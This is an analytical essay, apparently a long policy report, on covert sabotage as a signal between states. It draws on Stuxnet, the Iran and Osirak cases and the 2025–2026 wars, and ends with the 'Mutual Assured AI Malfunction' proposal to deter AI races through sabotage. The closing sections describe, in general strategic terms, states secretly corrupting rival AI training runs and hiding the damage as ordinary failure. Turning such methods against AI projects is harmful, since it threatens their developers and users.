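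Their main example is the CIA's overthrow of President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala in 1954, but the idea applies easily to AI. If a Chinese laboratory fell behind, American limits on advanced chip exports would be a ready explanation, whatever the real cause. That would help Washington deny sabotage and make it harder for Beijing to interpret the delay as a message.

### What leaders know and the public cannot prove

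The main reply to this problem is that leaders and the public see different evidence. In *Covert Communication* (2017), Carson and Yarhi-Milo dispute the common view that secret acts convey nothing. They ask whether the audience of a covert act understands what it means and whether the audience believes it. In one of their examples, Richard Nixon used the secret bombing of Cambodia to convey his intentions and coerce an enemy. Their case studies cover Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War.

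In *Article Review 76*, Lindsey O'Rourke sets out their reasons for thinking such acts credible (O'Rourke, 2017). Covert action uses up money and equipment that the state cannot get back, risks provoking the other side into escalating, and exposes a leader to trouble at home if opponents of the policy find out. A cautious leader would avoid all three, so one who goes ahead shows some determination.

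If this is right, a state can use the same operation to send a message to its rival's leaders while denying it to everyone else. The leaders may have a report from investigators who found the intruder's code, while newspaper readers know only that a new model is late. In the illustration, the leaders' suspicion could be 87 percent and the public's 18. The rival can also reply in secret. Carson suggests in his interview with E-International Relations that covert retaliation may express resolve too. Dan Reiter, another critic in Goddard's roundtable, describes the denial that often accompanies an open secret as a diplomatic "wink". The wink can work if the victim's government also has reason to keep quiet, as in tacit collusion.

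Separating the audiences is harder with a commercial data centre. The company's engineers would probably find the fault first, and customers might notice the interruption before any minister did. The company could publish its findings, as antivirus firms did with Stuxnet, and the attacker would lose its deniability. Or it could hide them from its own government to protect its reputation, in which case the attacker's message may never reach the leaders.

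A private signal also reaches few people. The leaders of one country may understand it while developers elsewhere still think the project failed by itself. This seriously limits its use for deterring a whole class of projects, and supporters of MAIM want states' readiness to sabotage AI projects to be common knowledge.

It is also unclear what exactly the leaders would understand. In O'Rourke's summary, Carson and Yarhi-Milo think that states share a "basic communicative grammar" for covert action. Reiter gives the example of calling soldiers "volunteers", which shows that a government wants others to treat its intervention as unofficial, though why this convention exists is less clear. Governments had decades of proxy wars in which to learn such conventions, but they have no comparable experience with ruined training runs, and a month's delay could mean "stop", "slow down" or "we want to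 talk". The attacker could explain itself through a private diplomatic channel, but if it did so in writing, the other side could keep the message as a confession.

O'Rourke mainly objects that the same evidence can suggest weakness. Covert action usually costs less than open force and carries less risk of escalation, which is often why a state chooses it. A leader who hides an operation from voters may be planning to drop it as soon as they find out. She quotes Richard Helms, a former CIA director, who said covert operations were designed not to "explode in the President's face". By her count, the United States attempted regime change covertly eleven times as often as overtly during the Cold War. In most covert cases, American leaders thought the stakes were too low for an invasion.

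Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that observers judge a covert act against the realistic alternatives. If open force is practically impossible, observers compare sabotage with diplomacy or doing nothing, so the sabotage looks determined. O'Rourke accepts this for operations against the Soviet Union and its European allies, where Washington had ruled out open war. She doesn't think it explains the operations in Guatemala or Chile, which the United States could have invaded.

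An American operation against a Chinese data centre would resemble the Soviet cases, because bombing a nuclear power is so dangerous. Beijing could reasonably infer from the sabotage that Washington cared a good deal, but it would have little reason to expect missiles to follow. O'Rourke complains that the message in the case studies sometimes seems to be only that the state was willing to intervene covertly. Sabotage may make a threat of more sabotage credible without making a threat of air strikes more credible.

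### Revealing a secret capability

A state could try to convince its rival beforehand by showing what it can do. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces the difficulty through Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In it, the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it, so the device deters nobody. A would-be saboteur has a further problem because, while a nuclear missile remains dangerous after its owner displays it, a rival that learns of a flaw in its own software can repair it.

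Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay have argued that secretly breaking into the computers that control a rival's nuclear weapons can lead both sides to enter a crisis expecting to win. The attacker knows that its rival is weaker than the rival believes, but can't correct the mistake without losing its access. In a wargame by Schneider and colleagues, teams with such access became overconfident, which gives the argument some support.

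States do sometimes reveal secret capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime competition a state weighs the political benefit of impressing its rival against the military value of surprise. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could replace and that it doubts its rival could counter. Holmes (2020) writes in *Article Review 145* that they were challenging what they saw as the conventional wisdom.

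By these standards, a state would rarely reveal a particular flaw in a data centre's software, because the owner could then remove it. It would lose less by advertising its general skill, perhaps by letting people learn about an old operation. Researchers had already exposed Stuxnet when American officials talked to the press about it, so other governments learned something about American skill and the United States lost little more.

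Disclosing a secret capability may also teach other states how to build it. Allison and Herzog (2020) challenged Green and Long on this risk in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. The worry has some basis, since the NSA noted in its 2013 memo that Iran had learned from an attack on its own oil industry.

A middle course is to hint at an ability without proving it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models an attacker and a defender whose ability to retaliate is hidden. The defender can't be certain who attacked it, and can send only vague signals about its strength. These signals still deter the attacker in some equilibria, where neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour. A state might similarly worry a rival with rumours that it can sabotage AI projects, leaving the rival to guess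 how many of the rumours are true.

### Blaming the wrong state

In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers through a connection in Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues use this episode to illustrate blaming the wrong attacker, one of three mistakes that a victim can make. The other two are missing an attack and seeing an attack where there was none.

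In their model, several states could attack one victim, but at most one, chosen at random, gets the opportunity. That state attacks if its gain exceeds the retaliation it expects. The victim then receives imperfect evidence about what happened. It benefits from punishing the guilty state and loses by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough who attacked. Everyone knows how good the victim's evidence is, but each state's exact gains are known only to that state.

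The model has a single equilibrium, in which potential attackers affect one another without dealing with each other directly. If one becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and the others less. The others then have less fear of punishment and attack more often. As Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News, a government that always suspects Russia and China first leaves North Korea and Iran free to attack.

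Better detection of attacks usually helps the victim, but sometimes it leads to more attacks. Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure of the culprit. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the third it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer be sure enough about either country, so it stops retaliating, and both attack whenever they can.

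Some states also try to shift suspicion to others. American officials say Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In an extension of the model, an attacker prefers to imitate states that are already aggressive and easy to identify, because the victim will readily believe those states are guilty.

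These results suggest a drawback that a saboteur could easily overlook. If the United States secretly sabotaged Chinese AI projects and China came to suspect it, China would also suspect Washington of causing every later fault. A third country could then attack the same projects and expect China to blame the United States. After several false American denials, China would have little reason to believe an honest one. The United States would also find it harder to deter attacks on its own data centres if many states had the skill and a reason to carry them out.

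The model assumes that the victim wants to retaliate once it knows who is guilty. This leaves out fear of war, one of the main reasons for restraint between nuclear powers. Beijing might hold back for that reason even with perfect evidence, which would weaken deterrence further. Baliga and colleagues find that a victim can do better by committing in advance to retaliate more often after some kinds of evidence, though sometimes less often when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Retaliating less often in ambiguous cases would limit the damage from mistaken retaliation, but it would also give a saboteur that knew about the policy a strong reason to leave ambiguous evidence.

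### Promises to stop

Sabotage can push a government towards an agreement only if the government believes the sabotage will end when it complies. A public threat of a missile strike includes a promise not to launch if the government complies, and everyone can see whether the attacker keeps it. With sabotage, the government has to take the attacker's word that it has stopped doing something it may never have admitted.

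In *Credible Commitment in Covert Affairs*, Spaniel and Poznansky (2018) explain how such a promise can become believable at home. Their model has an executive tempted by questionable covert action, a watchdog such as Congress or the press, and a potential whistleblower. An investigation takes the watchdog effort and drains the executive's resources and political capital even if he has done nothing wrong. He may therefore be better off giving up covert action than occasionally getting away with it. Since nobody would believe a promise alone, he raises the penalty for getting caught and makes whistleblowing easier. The watchdog then has good reason to trust him without investigating.

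Political Violence at Glance's *The Logic of Credible Commitments in the Covert Sphere* (2018) applies this argument to President Gerald Ford, who took office after the Watergate scandal, when the CIA faced allegations of assassination plots and domestic spying. Ford issued an executive order that banned political assassination and set up an Intelligence Oversight Board to help whistleblowers. Before the scandals, presidents had faced few consequences when caught and had shown no interest in reform.

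Ford was trying to reassure Americans. China could not question American officials under oath and would have to rely on an American whistleblower to expose an operation that many Americans might support. A later president can also change an executive order. If China promised to leave American laboratories alone, the United States would have even less evidence for judging whether to trust that promise.

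*Costly Concealment* (2022), by Yoder and Spaniel, reaches a somewhat more hopeful conclusion. In their model, keeping up a friendly public face while secretly planning something else burdens a hostile state, so friendly words can be reassuring even without a costly signal. This is plausible when a whole government would have to work around its own public position. But a small team of hackers can work without disrupting friendly diplomacy, so friendly words are weaker evidence about sabotage.

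Ordinary accidents would strain any agreement. If 30 percent of projects fail without sabotage, the target will still see many failures after the attacker stops, and have some reason to suspect each one. The attacker may also be unable to keep its promise, as the makers of Stuxnet would have been.

### Speed, intensity and control

A useful signal has to come at the right time, do enough damage to matter and leave other people's computers alone. Lennart Maschmeyer of ETH Zürich argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers can seldom do all three at once. He defines speed as the time from the start of an operation to its effects, intensity as how badly the operation hits each target and how many targets it hits, and control as covering both the target's systems and what happens to them.

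The three conflict because hackers depend on machines that belong to someone else. They need months to learn how an unfamiliar system works, and if they hurry they make mistakes. If they spread to more computers to do more damage, somebody is more likely to notice. Maschmeyer explains in his summary for Lawfare that a victim who finds the operation can cancel the stolen passwords, repair the flaws and delete the malware.

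He tested the theory on five cyberattacks against Ukraine, most of them by Sandworm, a highly skilled group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. He chose the case partly because the hackers had unusual advantages, including a familiar language, spies in Ukrainian institutions and Russian equipment in many Ukrainian plants. The earlier four show the pattern:

| Attack | Preparation and execution | What happened |
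|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | The hackers missed a security measure, and staff repaired the damage within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | The power went out, and operators restored it within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | The attack aimed at more severe effects but only partly worked, and its effects lasted 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | The malware destroyed data on a huge scale and spread far outside Ukraine |

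Maschmeyer judges that the first three had negligible strategic value. NotPetya did much more damage, but its makers lost control of it. Stuxnet was more precise, and he says it took five years to develop.

Maschmeyer studied only five attacks, all by one country, and could include only operations that somebody had discovered, so the most successful sabotage may be missing. He also measures success by a shift in the balance of power or progress towards Russia's main goals in Ukraine, which is a higher standard than a state would need if it wanted to delay a single project.

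Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several important factors. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that the trade-off applies in every setting because all such operations rely on secretly exploiting someone else's system. He added that the operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. An article in War on the Rocks partly disagrees about the cause, attributing the slowness of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, to habits inherited from the NSA, where operations take months or years. On this view, a different organisation could act within hours in some crises.

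Faster decisions would help most where the hackers already had access. A state could break into a rival's data centres years before it needed to and wait, but it would have to stay hidden all that time and keep up with every change of equipment. The first version of Stuxnet had the same weakness.

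## 2024 to 2026: the covert campaign against Iran turns into open war

Three years after the blackout at Natanz, Israel and Iran began to attack each other openly. The immediate cause was Israel's war with Hamas, a Palestinian armed group that Iran supports, rather than the nuclear program. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Hezbollah and other allies of Iran fired on Israel and on American forces in the region. In April 2024 an Israeli air strike on an Iranian consulate building in Damascus killed two generals. Iran responded with more than 300 drones and missiles, its first direct strike on Israeli territory, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*.

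Deniability still had some use at this point. On 19 April Israel hit an air defence radar near Isfahan and did not claim the strike. Iranian officials played it down, and neither government openly attacked the other's territory for the next five months. The episode is one of the clearer examples of tacit collusion in the conflict, although both sides had other reasons to stop. Washington was pressing Israel for restraint, and Israel and its partners had shot down nearly everything Iran fired.

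On 31 July 2024 a bomb in a Tehran guesthouse killed Ismail Haniyeh, the leader of Hamas. Iran blamed Israel at once, though Israel did not admit responsibility until December. Iran held back until an Israeli air strike in Beirut had also killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, and then fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October. Israel replied with what was then its largest direct attack on Iran, aimed at air defences and missile factories. By the end of the year Hezbollah was much weaker, the friendly government in Syria had fallen, and Iran had lost part of its own air defences. Bombing Iran's nuclear sites was therefore much less dangerous for Israel than it had been in the years of Stuxnet.

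### The twelve-day war of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in twenty years. The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day. American and Iranian negotiators had been about to hold a sixth round of talks. Davenport (2025) points out in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

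Israel's first targets included Natanz, missile sites, military commanders and scientists. Israeli officials told reporters that Mossad agents had smuggled drones into Iran before the war and used them against air defences and missile launchers, so the opening of the war was partly covert. But Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. On the night of 21 to 22 June the United States dropped twelve of its largest conventional bombs there. It also bombed the underground hall at Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. On 23 June Iran launched missiles at an American base in Qatar after a warning that limited the damage, and Trump announced a ceasefire.

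Iran's restraint weakens the case that deniability prevents escalation. The United States had bombed three nuclear sites and boasted about it, yet Iran warned of its retaliation in advance and stopped fighting almost immediately, under a ceasefire that lasted eight months. Fear of a larger war with the United States is enough to explain this, and it probably explains much of Iran's earlier restraint too.

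### Scientists killed openly

Israel had never claimed the earlier killings of Iranian scientists. This time its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that Israeli strikes had killed at least 14 physicists and nuclear engineers. The Israeli military said that nine died in the first wave, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). That is more than the whole covert campaign killed from 2010 to 2020. Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived the bomb on his car in 2010, was among the dead.

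The Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright and Spencer Faragasso's organisation, published a study of the dead in July 2025. It identified 19 people, eleven from a list the Israeli military had released and eight from Iranian media. All eleven on the Israeli list had links to SPND, the defence research organisation that grew out of the Amad Plan. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan, and six had been senior managers at SPND. Their expertise covered explosives, computer simulation and the device that starts a bomb's chain reaction.

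The Institute expects Iran to recover more slowly than after the earlier killings, partly because of the number of deaths. Israel also destroyed a copy of the weapons program's archive and bombed workshops that probably held equipment and data. During the war it threatened many other scientists through social media and offered rewards to informants. Anyone who joins secret nuclear work now has to fear both air strikes and colleagues who might report the project.

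The evidence is weaker for the eight people whom Israel did not list. The Institute found no public link between any of them and SPND or the Amad Plan. One was an AI specialist who apparently died because a building opposite his home exploded, and another was the wife of a man on the Israeli list. The size of the loss is uncertain even for the eleven whom Israel did list. Their average age was 60 and ten had held university posts, so they had rare experience but also decades in which to pass it on. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, expects Iran's replacements to be less qualified but to "get the job done eventually". Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, thinks the uranium matters more than the people, since the other steps are fairly well known.

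Zarka said that the deaths had set the program back by "quite a number of years", but he was defending his own government's operation. The Institute gives no figure. *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, which Albright and Faragasso wrote just after the war, mentioned only a short-term disruption. In 2026, another attack killed the head of SPND. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted by WWBL, said that the full effect on weapons work was still unclear, though the dead men's experience would be hard to replace.

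### The war of 2026

The second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The United States had been negotiating with Iran and demanding that it end all enrichment. Trump said the aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, prevent it from ever getting a nuclear weapon and end its support for armed groups abroad. He also encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government. The strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired at Israel, at American bases and at energy and civilian sites in the Gulf, including Amazon's data centres. It also choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

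Nuclear sites were a secondary target. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) reports that the first strikes hit none of them. In the following days, bombs damaged the entrance to the underground plant at Natanz, and Israel said it had destroyed a site near Tehran that could make a component for nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* records that on 27 March an attack put Iran's heavy water plant at Khondab out of operation and Iran reported another attack on a plant that processes uranium ore.

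No complete count of the dead exists. A human rights group has documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran, and one American strike on an elementary school killed at least 175 people. Thirteen American service members have also died.

The United States and Iran agreed a truce on 7 April and an interim deal in mid-June. Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026) reported in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* that the deal left the nuclear program to later negotiations. Each side has since accused the other of breaking the deal, and they have continued to exchange strikes. At the end of October, Trump had not decided whether to resume the bombing campaign but named Pickaxe Mountain, a site near Natanz, as a possible target, according to i24NEWS's *Trump says Iran talks progressing, singles out Pickaxe Mountain as potential target* (2026). On 9 November, Iran ruled out sending its enriched uranium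 abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026).

The war had not ended by early December. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that the US Navy was blockading Iran and had turned back 163 commercial ships, while Iran claimed that tankers were hitting mines in the strait. Trump said the United States was winning "without even using major force". Covert methods also remained in use. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American investigators were examining whether Iran was behind a series of cyberattacks on oil tankers.

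### What the open strikes achieved

Officials gave very different estimates of the damage done in June 2025. Davenport collected the first five estimates below. The last comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters in May 2026, as reported in Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

| Source of the estimate | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
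| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | The program lost perhaps a few months |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | June 2025 | Iran would need years to rebuild the three bombed sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons fell back by many years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June 2025 | Iran could resume enrichment in a matter of months |
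| Pentagon | 2 July 2025 | A setback of one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies | Reported in May 2026 | The time Iran would need for a bomb rose from three to six months to between nine months and a year |

Some of these figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild Fordow and Natanz but only months to start a few centrifuges somewhere else, and it would not need to rebuild the big plants to make one bomb. According to Fortune (2025), the Defense Intelligence Agency issued the lowest estimate the day after the strikes. The highest came from governments that had just carried out the bombing. The last estimate is the most useful, because analysts had more time to study the damage and because it measures what the attackers cared about most. It implies that the strikes gained about six months. Two months of fighting in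 2026 did not change that estimate, partly because American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces and partly because few accessible nuclear targets remained.

Bombing did far more damage to Iran's centrifuges than sabotage did. Stuxnet probably broke about 1,000, which Iran soon replaced. Natanz had more than 18,400 in its underground hall in June 2025, and Albright and Faragasso think that the site is probably out of operation and that Fordow is severely damaged or destroyed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 agreement, argues in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the strikes did more than diplomacy ever had, because for the first time since 2006 Iran is not enriching uranium. PBS reported that the IAEA cannot confirm that enrichment has stopped, because Iran ended its cooperation with the agency after the first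 war.

The bombs did much less damage to the uranium Iran had already enriched. According to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten nuclear weapons after further enrichment. Faragasso told Arab News that about half was probably in tunnels at Isfahan and the rest under rubble at Fordow (*Iran nuclear program ‘set back’ but not wiped out*). General Dan Caine, the most senior American military officer, reportedly told Congress that even the largest American conventional bomb could not destroy the Isfahan store.

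On this measure the 2015 agreement did better than the bombing. It required Iran to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 percent and its operating centrifuges by two-thirds, and inspectors could check both. FDD fairly points out that those limits would have expired after ten or fifteen years, but the bombing left a stock that the attackers could neither destroy nor count.

Open force also made the program harder to monitor, far more than sabotage had. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi was still asking for access at the UN Security Council in October 2026. IAEA inspectors had been due to visit the new Isfahan plant on the day the bombing began. In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency had told its members it did not know exactly where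 the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

### Did sabotage replace war, postpone it or prepare it?

In 2023 one could still argue that sabotage had replaced war. Israel's leaders had openly considered air strikes around 2012 but had not ordered them. According to David Sanger's account of Stuxnet, the Bush administration brought Israel into the operation partly to persuade it that there was an alternative to bombing. Tobey, however, sees attacks on scientists as acts of desperation by states that have no military or diplomatic option. If he is right, the alternative to some of the covert campaign was doing nothing, not war. Israel could not reach the most deeply buried sites, and the United States was unwilling to bomb them at the time.

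After June 2025, the most anyone can claim for sabotage is that it delayed Iran's program. Zarka said that Iran would have had a bomb long ago without repeated setbacks, each of which had "postponed a little bit the program". The best use of that time was the 2015 agreement. Sabotage may have helped to keep Iran's program small enough, and Israel patient enough, for diplomats to finish the agreement, which would be a real achievement even if each attack gained only months. The agreement then failed because Trump withdrew from it, not because of sabotage. Bunn (2026) points out in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* that the withdrawal freed Iran to make highly enriched uranium and develop better centrifuges.

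American agencies and the IAEA believe Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, which weakens this argument. If Iran's leaders had decided not to build a bomb, sabotage did not prevent one. Sanctions and Rouhani's election also explain the timing of the 2015 agreement at least as well as broken centrifuges do.

Sabotage may have prepared the way for war by making Iran's nuclear program more alarming and harder to destroy. The best evidence is Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran says it is building a centrifuge assembly plant like the one it lost at Natanz in July 2020. The Arms Control Association writes that the site may be deeper than Fordow, and Albright and Faragasso saw no damage there after the June 2025 strikes. The covert attack on an above-ground building thus led Iran to build one of the few important targets that open force may be unable to reach. Iran also moved equipment to a workshop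 at Isfahan after a drone attack on a centrifuge factory at Karaj in June 2021. Israel bombed the Karaj factory in June 2025, and strikes that month also hit the Isfahan workshop.

The uranium enriched to 60 percent and the loss of monitoring support the same conclusion. Iran began enriching to that level within a week of the 2021 blackout. Inspectors have been unable to track its centrifuge production since 2021, when Iran applied the law passed after Fakhrizadeh's death, so an unknown number of centrifuges may have survived the bombing.

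Still, Iran was burying nuclear sites before any known sabotage. Its weapons program began Fordow in the early 2000s, and a government that expects air strikes has reason to build underground even without sabotage. The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 had also removed much of Iran's reason to keep its uranium at low enrichment. Sabotage probably sped up both changes, but it did not start the digging and may not have been necessary for the higher enrichment.

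The covert campaign could also have helped Israel prepare for the war by giving it agents and information. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes from the precision of the strikes that the Mossad had penetrated the program deeply. Albright and Faragasso compared the bomb craters at Fordow with plans of the site that Israel had captured, and found that the bombs had hit points above the underground halls. They do not say whether American planners used the same documents, and the weak points were also visible in old satellite photographs. Sabotage and bombing both drew on Israel's espionage, but Israel might have had much of the same information in 2025 without ever attacking a centrifuge or a scientist, because a spy service can recruit agents and steal plans without damaging anything. Still, agents who had carried out attacks in Iran would have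 had practice that ordinary spies lacked.

### Iraq, and the trouble with a single case

Measuring the effect of sabotage would require knowing what would have happened in Iran without it. Comparing Iran before and after each attack is a poor substitute because too much else changed at the same times, including sanctions, presidents and the strength of Hezbollah. Israel's fear of an Iranian bomb also led to both the sabotage and the war, so sabotage would tend to come before war even if the sabotage had no effect on the war. The conclusion also depends on the date of the assessment. By 2016, sabotage had been followed by a nuclear agreement, but by 2026 it had also been followed by two wars.

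Iraq is a second case, with a much shorter covert phase. In the 1970s France agreed to build Iraq a research reactor near Baghdad, known as Osirak. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up parts for the reactor in a warehouse near Toulon, days before they were due to leave for Iraq. An unknown environmental group claimed responsibility, but most historians suspect Israel. In June 1980 someone murdered Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian engineer working for the Iraqi program, in his Paris hotel room. Jordan and Whitlark write, in an article reprinted by the Millennium Post, that the Mossad also allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home and his firm's offices that year as a warning to Iraq's European suppliers.

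None of this stopped the project. France repaired the damage and delivered the reactor. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it. Israel announced the strike and argued that it had to act before the reactor contained radioactive fuel. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Sabotage did not replace war here or postpone it for long, since the air strike came about two years after the first explosion.

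The strike had mixed results. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, concluded from Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no organised weapons program before the attack. After it, Saddam Hussein started a secret one, based on enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. This route was slower and the program was badly run, but within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, but he later made false claims about Iraqi weapons, so his figures may be unreliable. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

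Other scholars doubt that the bombing created Saddam's ambition. Hal Brands and David Palkki's *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) cites captured Iraqi records in which he discussed, before the strike, how nuclear weapons would help in a war against Israel. If he already wanted a bomb, the attack may mainly have changed how he pursued it. Scholars on both sides agree that the later effort was secret, and outsiders found it harder to monitor than a French reactor under inspection.

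Iraq and Iran both suggest that sabotage comes before open force, but they are not independent evidence, because Israel was the main attacker in each and its stated policy after 1981 was to prevent any enemy in the region from getting nuclear weapons. Israel has not always followed that order. In the early 1960s its agents sent letter bombs to German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt. The rocket program faded after West Germany drew many of the engineers home with better jobs, and Israel never had to bomb it. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria without any known sabotage campaign beforehand. It did not admit the strike for more than ten years, and Syria, which denied having a reactor, did not retaliate.

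Four cases involving one country are too few to show how often sabotage leads to war, but they suggest that the outcome depended heavily on what else happened during the sabotage. In Egypt, a third country removed the engineers. In Iraq, nothing else stopped the reactor. In Iran, an agreement limited the program for several years, but nothing replaced the agreement after Trump abandoned it.

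## 2025: the proposal to sabotage rival AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, three months before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They argued that states would sabotage one another's attempts to dominate AI, and that the expectation of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

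In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended that the United States race to AGI with a program like the Manhattan Project (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The paper was partly an answer to this plan. Hendrycks thought rivals would detect such a project and would not tolerate it. In a podcast interview, he said that satellites would spot the data centre and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025).

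### Why a lead would alarm rivals

The main danger described in the paper is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks said in the interview that a company with about 200 researchers might suddenly have roughly 100,000 artificial ones, working around the clock at roughly 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months could then grow until no rival could catch up.

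If the leading state kept control of the resulting system, it might learn to track nuclear submarines or shoot down incoming missiles, and its rivals could no longer count on retaliating after a nuclear attack. If it lost control, the system might endanger everyone, including the state's own allies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that rivals would act before the project finished. Mazarr doubts that any such moment will come, because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that neither country ever gains an absolute advantage.

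Delaney points out that the paper both forecasts that states will threaten each other's AI projects in any case and recommends that they make this arrangement more stable. Intelligence agencies can prepare sabotage without telling anyone, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is already the agencies' job. But under the recommendation, states would let their rivals know about these preparations.

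### The ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder with five rungs. The right-hand column adds what the target could work out at each one.

| Rung | What the attacker does | What the target can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies learn what the rival is building and where | Nothing, if the spies are good |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the work, so that training produces a disappointing system | The system is disappointing |
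| Overt cyberattack | Hackers visibly disrupt a data centre or its power supply | Someone has attacked |
| Kinetic attack | Armed forces physically strike the data centre | Someone has attacked, and almost certainly who |
| Wider hostilities | The attacker threatens or hits things that have nothing to do with AI | The two states are in open conflict |

The proposal compares covert sabotage with Stuxnet. The comparison suits the first version of that malware, which hid its damage among the ordinary breakdowns at Natanz. Fast16 would have been a closer match, but the public did not yet know what it did. But Stuxnet is a poor model for deterrence, because Iran kept adding centrifuges for about three years without knowing that they were under attack.

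Barnett and Scher add two precedents, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's program. In all these cases a state carried out sabotage, and none clearly shows a government giving up a project because it expected sabotage. Barnett and Scher still think the threat alone might lead states to police themselves, if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could see enough.

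Hendrycks wants the threat to be credible while provoking as little escalation as possible, and he called kinetic strikes "pretty needless". Deterrence would therefore depend mostly on lesser measures. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity". They think either might still take the risk, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. Until then, a target would have little reason to believe a threat of missile strikes, and cyberattack would be the most severe credible threat.

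### Cover from unpredictable training

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage of AI projects is unusually easy to hide, because developers cannot fully predict how a training run will turn out and may mistake the effects of an attack for bad luck. They conclude that some attacks could badly disrupt a project with very little diplomatic fallout.

A developer whose projects often fail anyway has little reason to suspect sabotage, so the point about cover is sound to that extent. It is a separate question how unpredictable large training runs are.

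The diplomatic claim is weaker, because it holds only while the target suspects nothing or prefers to keep quiet. If investigators found the intruder's code, the attacker would have to explain to the company's government, and perhaps to its customers, why it had secretly damaged a company that had attacked nobody. Iran did not go to war when it discovered Stuxnet, but American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks.

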